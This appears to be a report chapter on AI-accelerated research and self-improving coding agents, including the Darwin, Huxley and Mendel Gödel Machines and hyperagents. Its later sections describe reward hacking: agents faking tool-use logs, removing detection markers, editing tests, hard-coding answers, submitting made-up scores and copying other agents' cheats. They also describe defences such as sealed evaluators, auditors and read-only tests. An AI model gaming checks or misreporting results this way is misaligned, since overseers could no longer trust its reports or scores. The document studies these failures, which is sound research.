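At the start of the year, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using over $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's heaviest users have its Codex agent do many hours of work in a single day.

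OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. Tokens are an awkward measure of planning, because a decision to abandon a research idea may take one sentence while the code to test it takes thousands of lines. The small share alone would be weak evidence that the agents do little planning, but OpenAI also writes that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

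Agents also needed help with execution, with at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives newer figures from OpenAI's November report. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model to answer users). More permissions wouldn't necessarily fix the coding failures, because an agent with full access to a codebase can still write bad code.

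### Why lines of code overstate productivity

In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In March it asked 130 research staff to compare their output using its Mythos Preview model with what they would have produced without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

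The number of lines changed is a poor guide to the effort behind a code change. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that a 500-line mechanical renaming is quick, while a 60-line change to delicate logic can take a day. An agent can also write more code than the task needs, which raises the line count. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) still lists lines of code changed among the outputs of research, although the company had warned two months earlier that the relationship between code volume and research progress is uncertain.

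To measure effort, Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, for each merged pull request in Codex's public codebase. It then added up the estimates by day for each of 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2025, 2% of their working days contained work estimated to need more than 24 hours without AI, compared with 8% a year later. The early figure comes from only 101 working days, and the three models often disagreed about scale. For the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The rise is still fairly large, since the share was 1% or less in the second half of 2025 and about 5% in the first quarter of 2026.

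Even a perfect estimate of this kind would give only an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something simpler. In Anthropic's most striking example, from April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic presents the fixes as work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so its gain was the value of the fixes, which could be large or small, rather than four years of saved time.

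Demirer and colleagues compared the increase at successive stages of software production, for developers who had adopted all three generations of AI tools:

| What they counted | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A developer with 17 times as much code therefore released only 30% more software. Releases are also an imperfect measure, since each one could contain more improvements than before, but that probably can't explain such a wide gap.

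Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the human work that remains at each stage, including review. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. If the two have equal weight, which is a simplification for this example, the output of a stage is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

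where $X$ is what arrives from the previous stage and $H$ is human effort. When both equal 1, output is 1. Doubling $X$ while people do the same amount of work raises output to only 1.21, and even an unlimited supply of code can't push it past 1.26. To get more, people have to put in more effort or the AI has to take over some of their part.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. From mid-2025, the number of new apps rose in three of them and changed little in the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. Either many of the extra apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet. The data leave out internal company software, which is most of what an AI company would use to speed up its own research. A faster training program doesn't need to attract users to be useful, so the gains from internal software could be larger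 than the 30% increase in releases suggests.

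## Agents that rewrite their own code

Argon edited ADK, a framework that other people's agents run on, to make it faster. An agent can also edit the program that runs it, and the theory of how it should do this predates any program able to try. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) sets out in full the design mentioned earlier, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help.

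### Proof before every rewrite

The Gödel machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world, for instance by steering a robot, and may be fairly bad at it. The other searches for proofs. It works from axioms that describe the hardware, the starting code, the surroundings and a utility function $u$, which scores how much reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher produces candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs, and looks for one kind of theorem:

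$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the present code and go on searching})$$

Once it has a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which can replace anything, including the proof searcher.

The proof also has to show that making the rewrite now is better than continuing to search, which might turn up a better one. The comparison covers everything the machine will do later, including its later rewrites, so a change that brought in more reward today but left the machine much worse at improving itself would fail. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function, but no practical system has a guarantee like this.

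These proofs are hard to get. To prove that its repair helps, the earlier agent that repairs its own file-reading tool would need axioms about which file names users will send and how much harm each failure would do. If the agent runs on a language model, it would also need axioms about how the model will react to the new tool, and nobody knows how to write those. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which might help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another.

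The search is also too slow to be practical at first. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of the running time that shrinks with the program's length. In a language with 10 instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets about one part in $10^{20}$. If that program needs one second to write its proof, the search takes roughly $10^{20}$ seconds, more than 200 times the age of the universe. Schmidhuber proves that the searcher has an optimal order of complexity, but this ignores constant factors, and the constant factor here is $10^{20}$. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but the initial searcher would first have to find a proof that justifies the change.

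Some useful rewrites have no proof, because any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber doesn't consider this a big practical problem and points out that some proofs are easy, such as showing that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the moment it takes to install the faster version. His view is reasonable for edits that increase speed without changing the output. But most edits to a coding agent change what the agent does, and the only practical way to find out whether those edits help is to try them.

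### Testing instead of proving

Later systems change their code first and then count how many tasks the new version solves. The Self-Taught Optimizer, from 2024, is a program that can improve other programs, including itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain that it judges a new version of itself by the solutions that version produces. Gödel Agent, from the same year, changes its own code while running, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

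The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) followed in 2025 and used one agent both to solve programming tasks and to edit its own codebase. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA's loop. The agent runs a benchmark, and the best version so far becomes the editor. One of its helpers reads the records of earlier versions and proposes an improvement, another writes the code, and a separate check follows.

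A test establishes far less than a proof would. It covers only the tasks someone chose, its result varies from run to run, and it measures how well the new version codes now, not how the edit will affect later edits. An agent that always builds on its best version so far can also get stuck if the next improvement requires a change that lowers the score at first.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to avoid such dead ends by keeping nearly every version that worked, including the poor ones. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple agent, built around the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent can run commands, and it has an editor that can only show or overwrite whole files. The system then repeats these steps, producing 80 new agents in all:

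1. It picks a parent from the archive of stored agents. Each agent's chance is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n}$$

   where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks it solves and $n$ is the number of its children that can still edit code.

2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed, along with the parent's code. It picks one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.

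3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.

4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more, and on SWE-bench the strongest agents then get another 140.

5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even when it scores lower than its parent.

The formula in the first step gives agents with few children a better chance of being picked. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. Two ancestors of the eventual winner on SWE-bench scored worse than their own parents.

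SWE-bench asks an agent to fix real issues in Python projects, and the system raised its score there from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human engineer might well have made the edits behind these gains. The agents gave their editor a way to show selected lines and replace a single piece of text. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. Some of the improvement comes from using more computing, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run than the first.

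The Polyglot figures also show how much scores from a search can overstate the best agent's performance. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. If someone tries 80 agents on the same small set of tasks and picks the top scorer, part of that agent's lead will be luck or a good fit to those tasks.

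Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: each edit builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-modification: the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Each edit builds on the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

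Without the archive, the system barely improved, because one bad edit made every later edit harder. The run without self-modification gives less support to the idea of recursion, because an editor that never changed still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench. Most of the improvement therefore came from trying many edits and keeping the useful ones. Letting the edited agents do the editing added the other 11 points.

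There is also some more direct evidence that the edited agents had become better editors. In the full system, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit.

These comparisons come from very few runs. One run of the full system on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, over twice the roughly $10,000 cost of a run without self-modification or without the archive, for the same number of new agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues reply that the cheaper versions had stalled, and the progress curves of those versions do flatten, but a comparison at equal cost would be more convincing. They tested stability on the much cheaper Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

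The model that diagnoses failures has access to the benchmark's hidden tests, so it could suggest edits that hard-code the answers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues read the logs and edits and found no sign of this, though the system tampered with its own checks in a side experiment.

A good scaffolding edit should still help with a different model. The agent that the system developed on SWE-bench passes this test easily. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19% of the tasks and the edited one 59.5%. With o3-mini, the figures were 23% and 33%. The agent developed on Polyglot gains much less from its edits when the model changes. They raised its score from 32.0% to 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 35.6% to 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang, Hu and colleagues take these results too as a sign that the improvements generalise, but a gain of just over one percentage point looks more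 like no transfer.

All these 2025 scores are now out of date. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with an agent on a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that solved 68.3% of a 60-task sample of SWE-bench before it had edited anything. The 2025 comparisons between versions are still useful because they concern the method more than the model.

### Why a good agent can have poor descendants

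The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that a better programmer is also better at reprogramming itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants.

An agent's own score was only weakly correlated with how well its descendants did. For the Darwin Gödel Machine the correlation was 0.29 on a SWE-bench sample and 0.38 on Polyglot, and for SICA it was 0.44 and 0.27. Squaring these numbers suggests that an agent's own score accounts for only about 7% to 19% of the variation in its descendants' performance. Some of the weakness may be noise, since each score comes from a limited number of tasks, but that noise also affects any search that uses these scores to choose parents.

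Wang and colleagues replaced the agent's own score with a measure of its whole family. In biology, a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. They define an agent's clade-metaproductivity as

$$\mathrm{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right]$$

where $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ when the search ends and $U$ is the share of tasks an agent solves. In words, it is the score that the best member of the family can be expected to reach. Nobody can know this in the middle of a search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling the test results of every family member so far:

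$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{passes in the clade}}{\text{passes} + \text{failures in the clade}}$$

The Huxley-Gödel Machine favors agents with a high success rate when their results are pooled with those of their descendants. Suppose one agent passes 12 of 20 tasks and its two children pass 9 and 6, while a second agent passes 8 and its two children pass 12 and 13. The first agent scores higher on its own, but its family passes 27 of 60 and the second agent's family passes 33 of 60, so the system is more likely to build on the second agent.

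This estimate predicted descendants' success better, with correlations of 0.78 on the SWE-bench sample and 0.63 on Polyglot. Those figures give more weight to agents with more test results. If every agent counts equally, the SWE-bench correlation drops to 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44, while the Polyglot one rises to 0.87. The family measure seems better, but it's hard to say by how much.

Wang and colleagues prove that a search with access to the true clade measure could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that proofs use none of the budget, that every edit uses one unit of it and that only the final agent matters. The real system estimates the measure from test results, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

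Starting from the same agent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.7%), the Darwin Gödel Machine 32 (53.3%) and SICA 30 (50%). These differences are small. The Huxley-Gödel Machine had a clearer advantage in computing, using 517 processor-hours against the Darwin Gödel Machine's 1,231, partly because it runs edits and tests in parallel and does not run the full set of tests on every new agent.

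Wang and colleagues describe their best agent as human-level, meaning that its design is about as good as the best human designs. They compared it with SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, using the same model for both. On 207 tasks that were not used in the search, their agent solved 83 (40.1%) and SWE-agent solved 82 (39.6%). Their agent's starting version scored 34.8%. The search therefore brought a simple design level with a good human one, which is impressive even though a one-task lead is too small to call a win.

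### Learning more from each failure

The Huxley-Gödel Machine improves the choice of which agent to edit. The Mendel Gödel Machine, from August 2026, keeps that selection method but changes the evidence used for each edit. Earlier systems usually showed the editor one failed attempt, which can make it hard to tell whether the agent has a recurring flaw or failed by chance.

Liu, Liu and colleagues therefore let the editor compare attempts. It can look at how one agent behaved on several tasks, or at how two agents from different branches of the archive handled the same task. If only one of the two solved it, the other looks for something in the successful attempt that it can build into its own code. These comparisons use records the search already has, so they need no extra test runs.

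Comparing failed tasks might help an editor find the faulty part of an agent. Suppose a failed task depends on 10 parts of the agent and one of them is faulty. An editor that picks a part at random has a one in 10 chance of finding the fault. If another task fails for the same reason and the two tasks share only two parts, the fault must be in one of those two, and the chance rises to one in two. If the failures have different causes, the comparison leads the editor to the wrong place.

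With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and the same number of edits and tests for both systems, the Mendel Gödel Machine improved from 68.3% to 78.3% on the SWE-bench sample, while the older Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3%, a difference of three tasks out of 60. The gap was much larger on a Polyglot sample, where the Mendel Gödel Machine rose from 50.8% to 93.2% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the Mendel Gödel Machine scored 93.3%. Its score on the Polyglot sample fell to 79.7% when Liu, Liu and colleagues removed the comparison across tasks, and to 74.6% when they removed the comparison across agents.

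Liu, Liu and colleagues also tested the finished agents on new benchmarks without further editing. On SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks in larger codebases, the agent developed on Polyglot scored 26.7%, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent fell to 13.3%. The agent developed on SWE-bench also worked with a different model, raising DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 45% to 75% on the same sample. These results are better evidence of general improvement than the Darwin Gödel Machine produced on Polyglot, though the researchers warn that they could afford few independent runs.

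The agents rewrote agents, but researchers devised the clade measure and the comparisons between failures and wrote them into the search. If improving the search depends on a research group publishing a paper every few months, the pace of human research still limits the full loop.

### Editing the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine can edit only part of itself. Its agents edit the code they later use to make more edits, but the step that diagnoses failures and decides what to work on stays as its designers wrote it. This limit is tolerable for coding agents because rewriting an agent is itself a coding task. An agent that got better at writing poetry wouldn't become better at rewriting its own code.

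In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts: a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that can rewrite either part, including itself. The archive and the method for choosing parents come from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both stay fixed in the main experiments, as do the tests and the model.

The new system did about as well as the old one on coding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tried it on predicting which research papers a conference would accept, and on designing rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. Its median score rose from 0 to 0.71 on the paper task and from 0.06 to 0.37 on the robot task. A version whose meta agent could not change scored 0 and 0.21, and the differences were statistically significant. When people rewrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's diagnosis step by hand for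 each field, it scored 0.59 and 0.35, and its remaining difference from the new system could be due to chance.

The starting score of zero is a bit misleading. The first agent failed at judging papers because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the early progress was learning to use the right one.

The more interesting experiment measured whether the meta agents had become better at improving things in general. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues define improvement@k as the test score of the best agent that a meta agent can produce within $k$ attempts, minus the score of the agent it started with. They freeze the meta agent while they measure, so that it can't improve during the test. They took meta agents from the runs on papers and robots and gave them 50 attempts in a new field, grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems:

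| What they carried over from the earlier runs | Median improvement@50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, so the earlier runs had passed on a better way of making improvements. Over those runs, the meta agents had added code to track scores across versions and a memory for conclusions and plans. According to one stored note, version 55 judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, version 64 was more balanced, and the next version should combine them. Here too, the starting agent failed on the answer format, so some of the gap between 0 and 0.62 may come from getting the format right.

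Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then ran the systems for longer, with the meta agents free to change again. After 200 rounds of mathematics grading, the runs that began with experienced hyperagents reached a median score of 0.64. Runs that began from scratch reached 0.61, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Experience gave the system a head start, but the runs from scratch had nearly caught up by the end. If the improvements had compounded strongly, the gap should have grown, although scores get harder to raise as they go up, which could have hidden some of the effect. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

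AIDE², which Weco AI announced in July 2026, applies self-editing to an agent that does machine-learning research. The original agent, AIDE, runs experiments on candidate programs and refines the most promising ones. Jiang's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* describes how AIDE² adds an outer loop that rewrites this agent. The run took about 100 outer steps over eight days, according to AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026). Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that the resulting agent beat a version that Weco's experts had tuned by hand for two years.

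The comparison between eight days and two years slightly overstates the system's ability, because people had already worked out what such a research agent should do and how to score it. Still, the system beat its own makers' tuning, so it did more than pick easy fixes. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) adds that the outer loop used a score hidden from the inner agent, and that the inner agent's rate of cheating on its tasks fell from 63% to 34% during the run.

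Weco calls this recursive self-improvement. Rewriting the inner agent seven times makes a better researcher, but the process becomes recursive in the stronger sense only if that researcher then takes over the outer loop and does that job better too. Weco sells tools for this kind of automated research, so an independent replication would be useful.

### What stays fixed

In the Gödel-machine systems, from the Darwin Gödel Machine to the Mendel Gödel Machine, the model's weights never change. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper leaves rewriting the training code to future work because training a large model is so expensive. Better editing tools, a memory and a second attempt can all help a model use the ability it already has, and the rise from 50.8% to 93.2% on Polyglot shows that a lot of that ability can be unused. But the same model proposes every edit, so any improvement in its editing has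 to come from the code around it.

The gains are also tied to tasks that a computer can mark. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, surveyed 45 recent systems and found that 69% improve against a target such as a test suite, an answer key or a numerical score. They also counted 55 improvement loops across 22 fields, though eight of those fields had none. All but two of the loops relied on automatic tests, simulations or reproducing a published result.

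Tan and colleagues found that the link with ease of marking remained after they allowed for how much the models knew, so weakness in the other fields doesn't seem to fully explain the pattern. Models do reasonably well on exam questions in economics and history, for instance, but there is no easy way to test whether a piece of historical research is good.

Even in programming, agents eventually solve nearly all of a fixed test. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the Mendel Gödel Machine's agent solves 96.9% of Polyglot, leaving only seven of the 225 tasks to guide further edits. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), by a team that includes researchers at the University of Cambridge, NVIDIA and Flower Labs, describes the same limit and presents a method for letting self-editing agents continue past it.

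Tan and colleagues also report a finding that bears more directly on recursion: in the systems they surveyed, the procedure that makes the improvements is "almost always a fixed program". They have a reason to stress this, because they use it to argue for their own system, MetaRSI, which revises its improvement procedure as it goes. But the history of the Gödel-machine designs supports them, since people had to do new work to improve how each system searched. Hyperagents is an exception, though its rules for choosing parents and testing children stayed fixed in the main runs.

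### What would count as evidence of recursion

A rising benchmark score doesn't show that an agent is getting better at improving itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 19 points with an editor that never changed, so plain trial and error should raise scores too. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asks for the updated agent to be compared with a frozen copy of the old one, under the same conditions and on new tasks, with costs and any losses reported alongside the gains. That comparison would show whether the agent had improved, but to show recursion, researchers would have to run the same kind of comparison on the improvers, the systems that make the edits.

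Let $G_n$ be the gain that the improver from generation $n$ can produce on a set budget, starting from a standard agent, with the same model and in a field new to the improver. If $G_1$ is greater than $G_0$, the improver has become better at improving agents. Hyperagents provides good evidence of this, with a gain of 0.62 for the later improver and 0.00 for the original. The next step is to show that improver 1 can build improver 2 without human help, and that $G_2$ is greater than $G_1$. Improver 2 should also beat whatever improver 0 could have built with the same total budget, because otherwise the extra gain might come only from a larger budget.

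Even if $G_n$ rose many times in a row, growth wouldn't necessarily be speeding up. The increases could shrink each time, as they do for Yampolskiy's program that speeds itself up. Growth would compound only if each generation reached a new, equally hard goal in less time or for less money than the one before.

Researchers could test for a second generation of improvement with existing tools. They could freeze the meta agents from the end of the mathematics-grading runs and give them 50 attempts in a fourth field, alongside frozen meta agents from the earlier runs on papers and robots. If the more experienced agents did clearly better, that would be the first good sign of such improvement. If they did about the same, there may be only a few useful tricks, such as keeping a memory and tracking scores, which an agent discovers once.

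## What happens when the AI can change its own tests

Comparing one generation of agents with the next only works if both take the same tests. An agent that can edit its own code can often edit its tests too, because the tests are usually ordinary files in the same project.

Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tests, then deletes 20 that it fails. It now passes 60 of 80 and reports 75%. Another agent fixes real faults until it passes 75 of the original 100, and also reports 75%. If someone kept a copy of the original tests that the agents couldn't reach, running it would expose the difference, because the first agent would drop back to 60%.

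Write access to tests is riskier than write access to code because an improvement loop keeps edits that raise the test score. The loop discards an edit that breaks the agent's file reader, since more tests fail, but keeps one that weakens the tests so that more of them pass. It then uses the weaker tests to score every later edit, so in the example, fixing the code for any of the 20 deleted cases would no longer raise the agent's score. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because a search that tries enough edits may by chance find one that weakens a test.

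Reward hacking is when a system earns a high score in a way the test's designers didn't intend. The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes two forms in programming. In test-oracle tampering, the system changes whatever decides if an answer is right, such as the expected output or a marker that makes the software skip a test. In visible-test overfitting, it leaves the tests alone and fits its code to them. For example, a payroll program that recognises the test file "March hours.csv" and prints the expected total would pass the test but fail on April's hours.

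### The markers that the Darwin Gödel Machine removed

The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own agents and tests the results. Its agents sometimes faked tool use. When the record of earlier work grew long, they would write out a test command and a list of passing results as plain text, without running anything. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, the agent later read these fake logs and treated them as proof that its edits had passed.

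Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to stop agents from making up tool use. Their software put special markers in the log whenever an agent really used a tool. A model making up tool use would imitate the log, markers included, so a checking function searched the model's own text for them. Scores ranged from 0 to 2, and to get a 2, an agent had to show no made-up tool use on three programming tasks and use real tools throughout.

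Over 150 rounds, one agent legitimately reached a score of 1.67. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage. One of those edits removed the code that wrote the markers used to detect invented results, although the instructions said to leave the markers alone. The model could still invent results, but the checking function could no longer detect them.

The researchers caught this because the system stores every version with the edit that produced it, so they could read the changes that led to the perfect score. That worked well for a single experiment with 150 agents, but a company that merges thousands of changes a week would need a way to decide which ones to read.

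The agent never touched the checking function, which the researchers had hidden from it. Hiding the function made this kind of cheating less common, but the agent still controlled the log that the function read. A protected evaluator therefore has to collect its own evidence, for instance by having the sandbox record which commands run. Tan and colleagues put a sealed evaluator in their MetaRSI system, outside the data, scaffolding and weights that the system can change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest also including a part that the agent can't modify and that can halt the rest.

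### Auditing the edits

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for similar edits in the published records of several systems. An AI auditor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the changes from each round. It flagged at least one problem in 63.1% of rounds for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 73.6% for Hyperagents, but only 18.3% for AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows. Some flagged edits from the first ten rounds were still in the final best agents, 80 to 100 rounds later.

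These rates probably overstate the amount of cheating. Wang, Zhang and Shao define tampering broadly, including incomplete records and results credited to the wrong version. Luna, the auditor, also makes mistakes. When they planted both tampering and similar-looking harmless edits in real changes, Luna caught 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If a round without tampering contains ten such harmless edits and the errors are independent, Luna has a 48% chance of flagging at least one. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms than ones written to resemble tampering, so the true false-alarm rate is uncertain.

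An auditor like this could still help people check changes to tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that found the most planted tampering, caught 86.7% of it and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless edits. At those rates, if it screened 2,000 edits, 20 of which contained tampering, it would flag about 17 of those 20 and 184 harmless ones. A person would then have about 200 edits to read instead of 2,000, but would not see about three of the edits that contained tampering.

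Requiring a person to approve every change to a test file is simpler. The reviewer mainly has to ask why the test changed, and there is often a good reason, such as a feature that the company has dropped. This rule would catch the 20 deleted tests but not the payroll program that detects its test file, because that edit is in the program.

### How often coding agents game their tests

Coding agents also game tests when nobody has asked them to improve themselves. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes models from several developers trying to raise their scores by modifying tests or scoring code, often successfully. Asking them to stop didn't reliably work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a METR comparison in which the cheating rate was 80% both with the original prompt and after METR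 added "Please do not cheat."

Cheating is hard to count when an honest solution would also pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering tests to contradict the written task, for example by requiring a function to report that 7 isn't a prime number. The researchers told agents to follow the written task, so any pass meant that the agent had cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of large-codebase problems, but only 2.9% of a comparable set of small ones.

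Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned whatever it wanted, or created values that claimed to be equal to anything. Zhong and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Making the tests read-only prevented edits to them. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated that way, but it couldn't stop an agent from writing code to suit a particular test.
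- Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing. Agents also solved fewer ordinary problems, since they had lost useful feedback.
- Letting an agent stop and flag a faulty task for a person cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% on one set of large-codebase problems. It did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.
- Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on small problems, but only from 66% to 54% on large ones.

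Most real tasks have an honest solution, so these rates are a poor guide to how often agents cheat in normal work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that they could complete properly. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one case, DeepSeek's model had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the checking program, noticed that the program never opened the trained model, and handed in an empty file in place of the model, along with made-up scores. Closing off easy exploits, such as access to the grader's private files, cut the exploit rate by 88% without making agents less successful at the tasks.

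The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, but the problem persists in newer ones. Rogero cites an audit by the coding company Cursor, which judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro were known fixes that the model had retrieved rather than worked out. But Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used hidden tests to measure how much visible tests overstate agents' success. It gave agents 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests combined the same features in realistic ways. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between the visible and hidden scores grew by about 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line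 table of answers to the test inputs instead of a working compiler.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad, because an agent could build every feature honestly and still fail to make them work together. But the visible score is misleading for a self-improvement loop in either case. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it, which is a problem for systems that improve by searching.

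Hidden tests stop working once an agent can see them. Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its submissions to METR that revealed a hidden test suite. Even a test that no agent ever sees becomes less useful each time a loop uses it to pick a winner, which is also why the Darwin Gödel Machine's search overstated its best agent's Polyglot score. One solution is to keep another hidden set for a single final comparison.

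Cheating can also spread from one agent to the next. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using programming problems with a faulty test that agents could pass only by breaking a rule. Among agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when they worked alone, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

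Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the shared record cheated. Self-improving systems often keep an archive or memory for later agents to build on, so their owners should probably remove rejected cheats from what those agents can read, while keeping a copy for human auditors. Warnings also help. In another of Vaid's experiments, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 2 did so after honest agents had posted two warnings.

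### The verification hierarchy

Some evaluators are harder to fool than others. Chen and colleagues arrange them in a hierarchy, here from strongest to weakest:

| Evaluator | Example for the payroll program | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A checked proof that no file name can crash it | Covers only what the proved statement says |
| Execution feedback | A test suite that tries 100 file names | Faulty code can pass an incomplete set of tests |
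| Learned judge | A second AI model that reads the code and grades it | The judge makes mistakes, which a system can learn to exploit |
| Self-assessment | The first model's confidence in its own repair | A model can be confident and wrong |

Chen and colleagues observe that the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement come from systems with the strongest evaluators. They call this a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". Two of their examples, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, generate programs and score each one automatically. FunSearch found new mathematical constructions, and AlphaEvolve found faster routines that Google now uses in its AI infrastructure.

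Results further down the hierarchy are less convincing. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which coding agents wrote research papers. When automated reviewers saw only the manuscripts, the best agent's papers scored as well as the average human submission to a leading conference. Reviewers who also looked at the underlying code and data found these scores too generous. In another experiment, models from three providers criticised their own answers for ten rounds, and the amount of substantive change fell by 55%. Adding one outside check in the third round led them to make substantive changes again.

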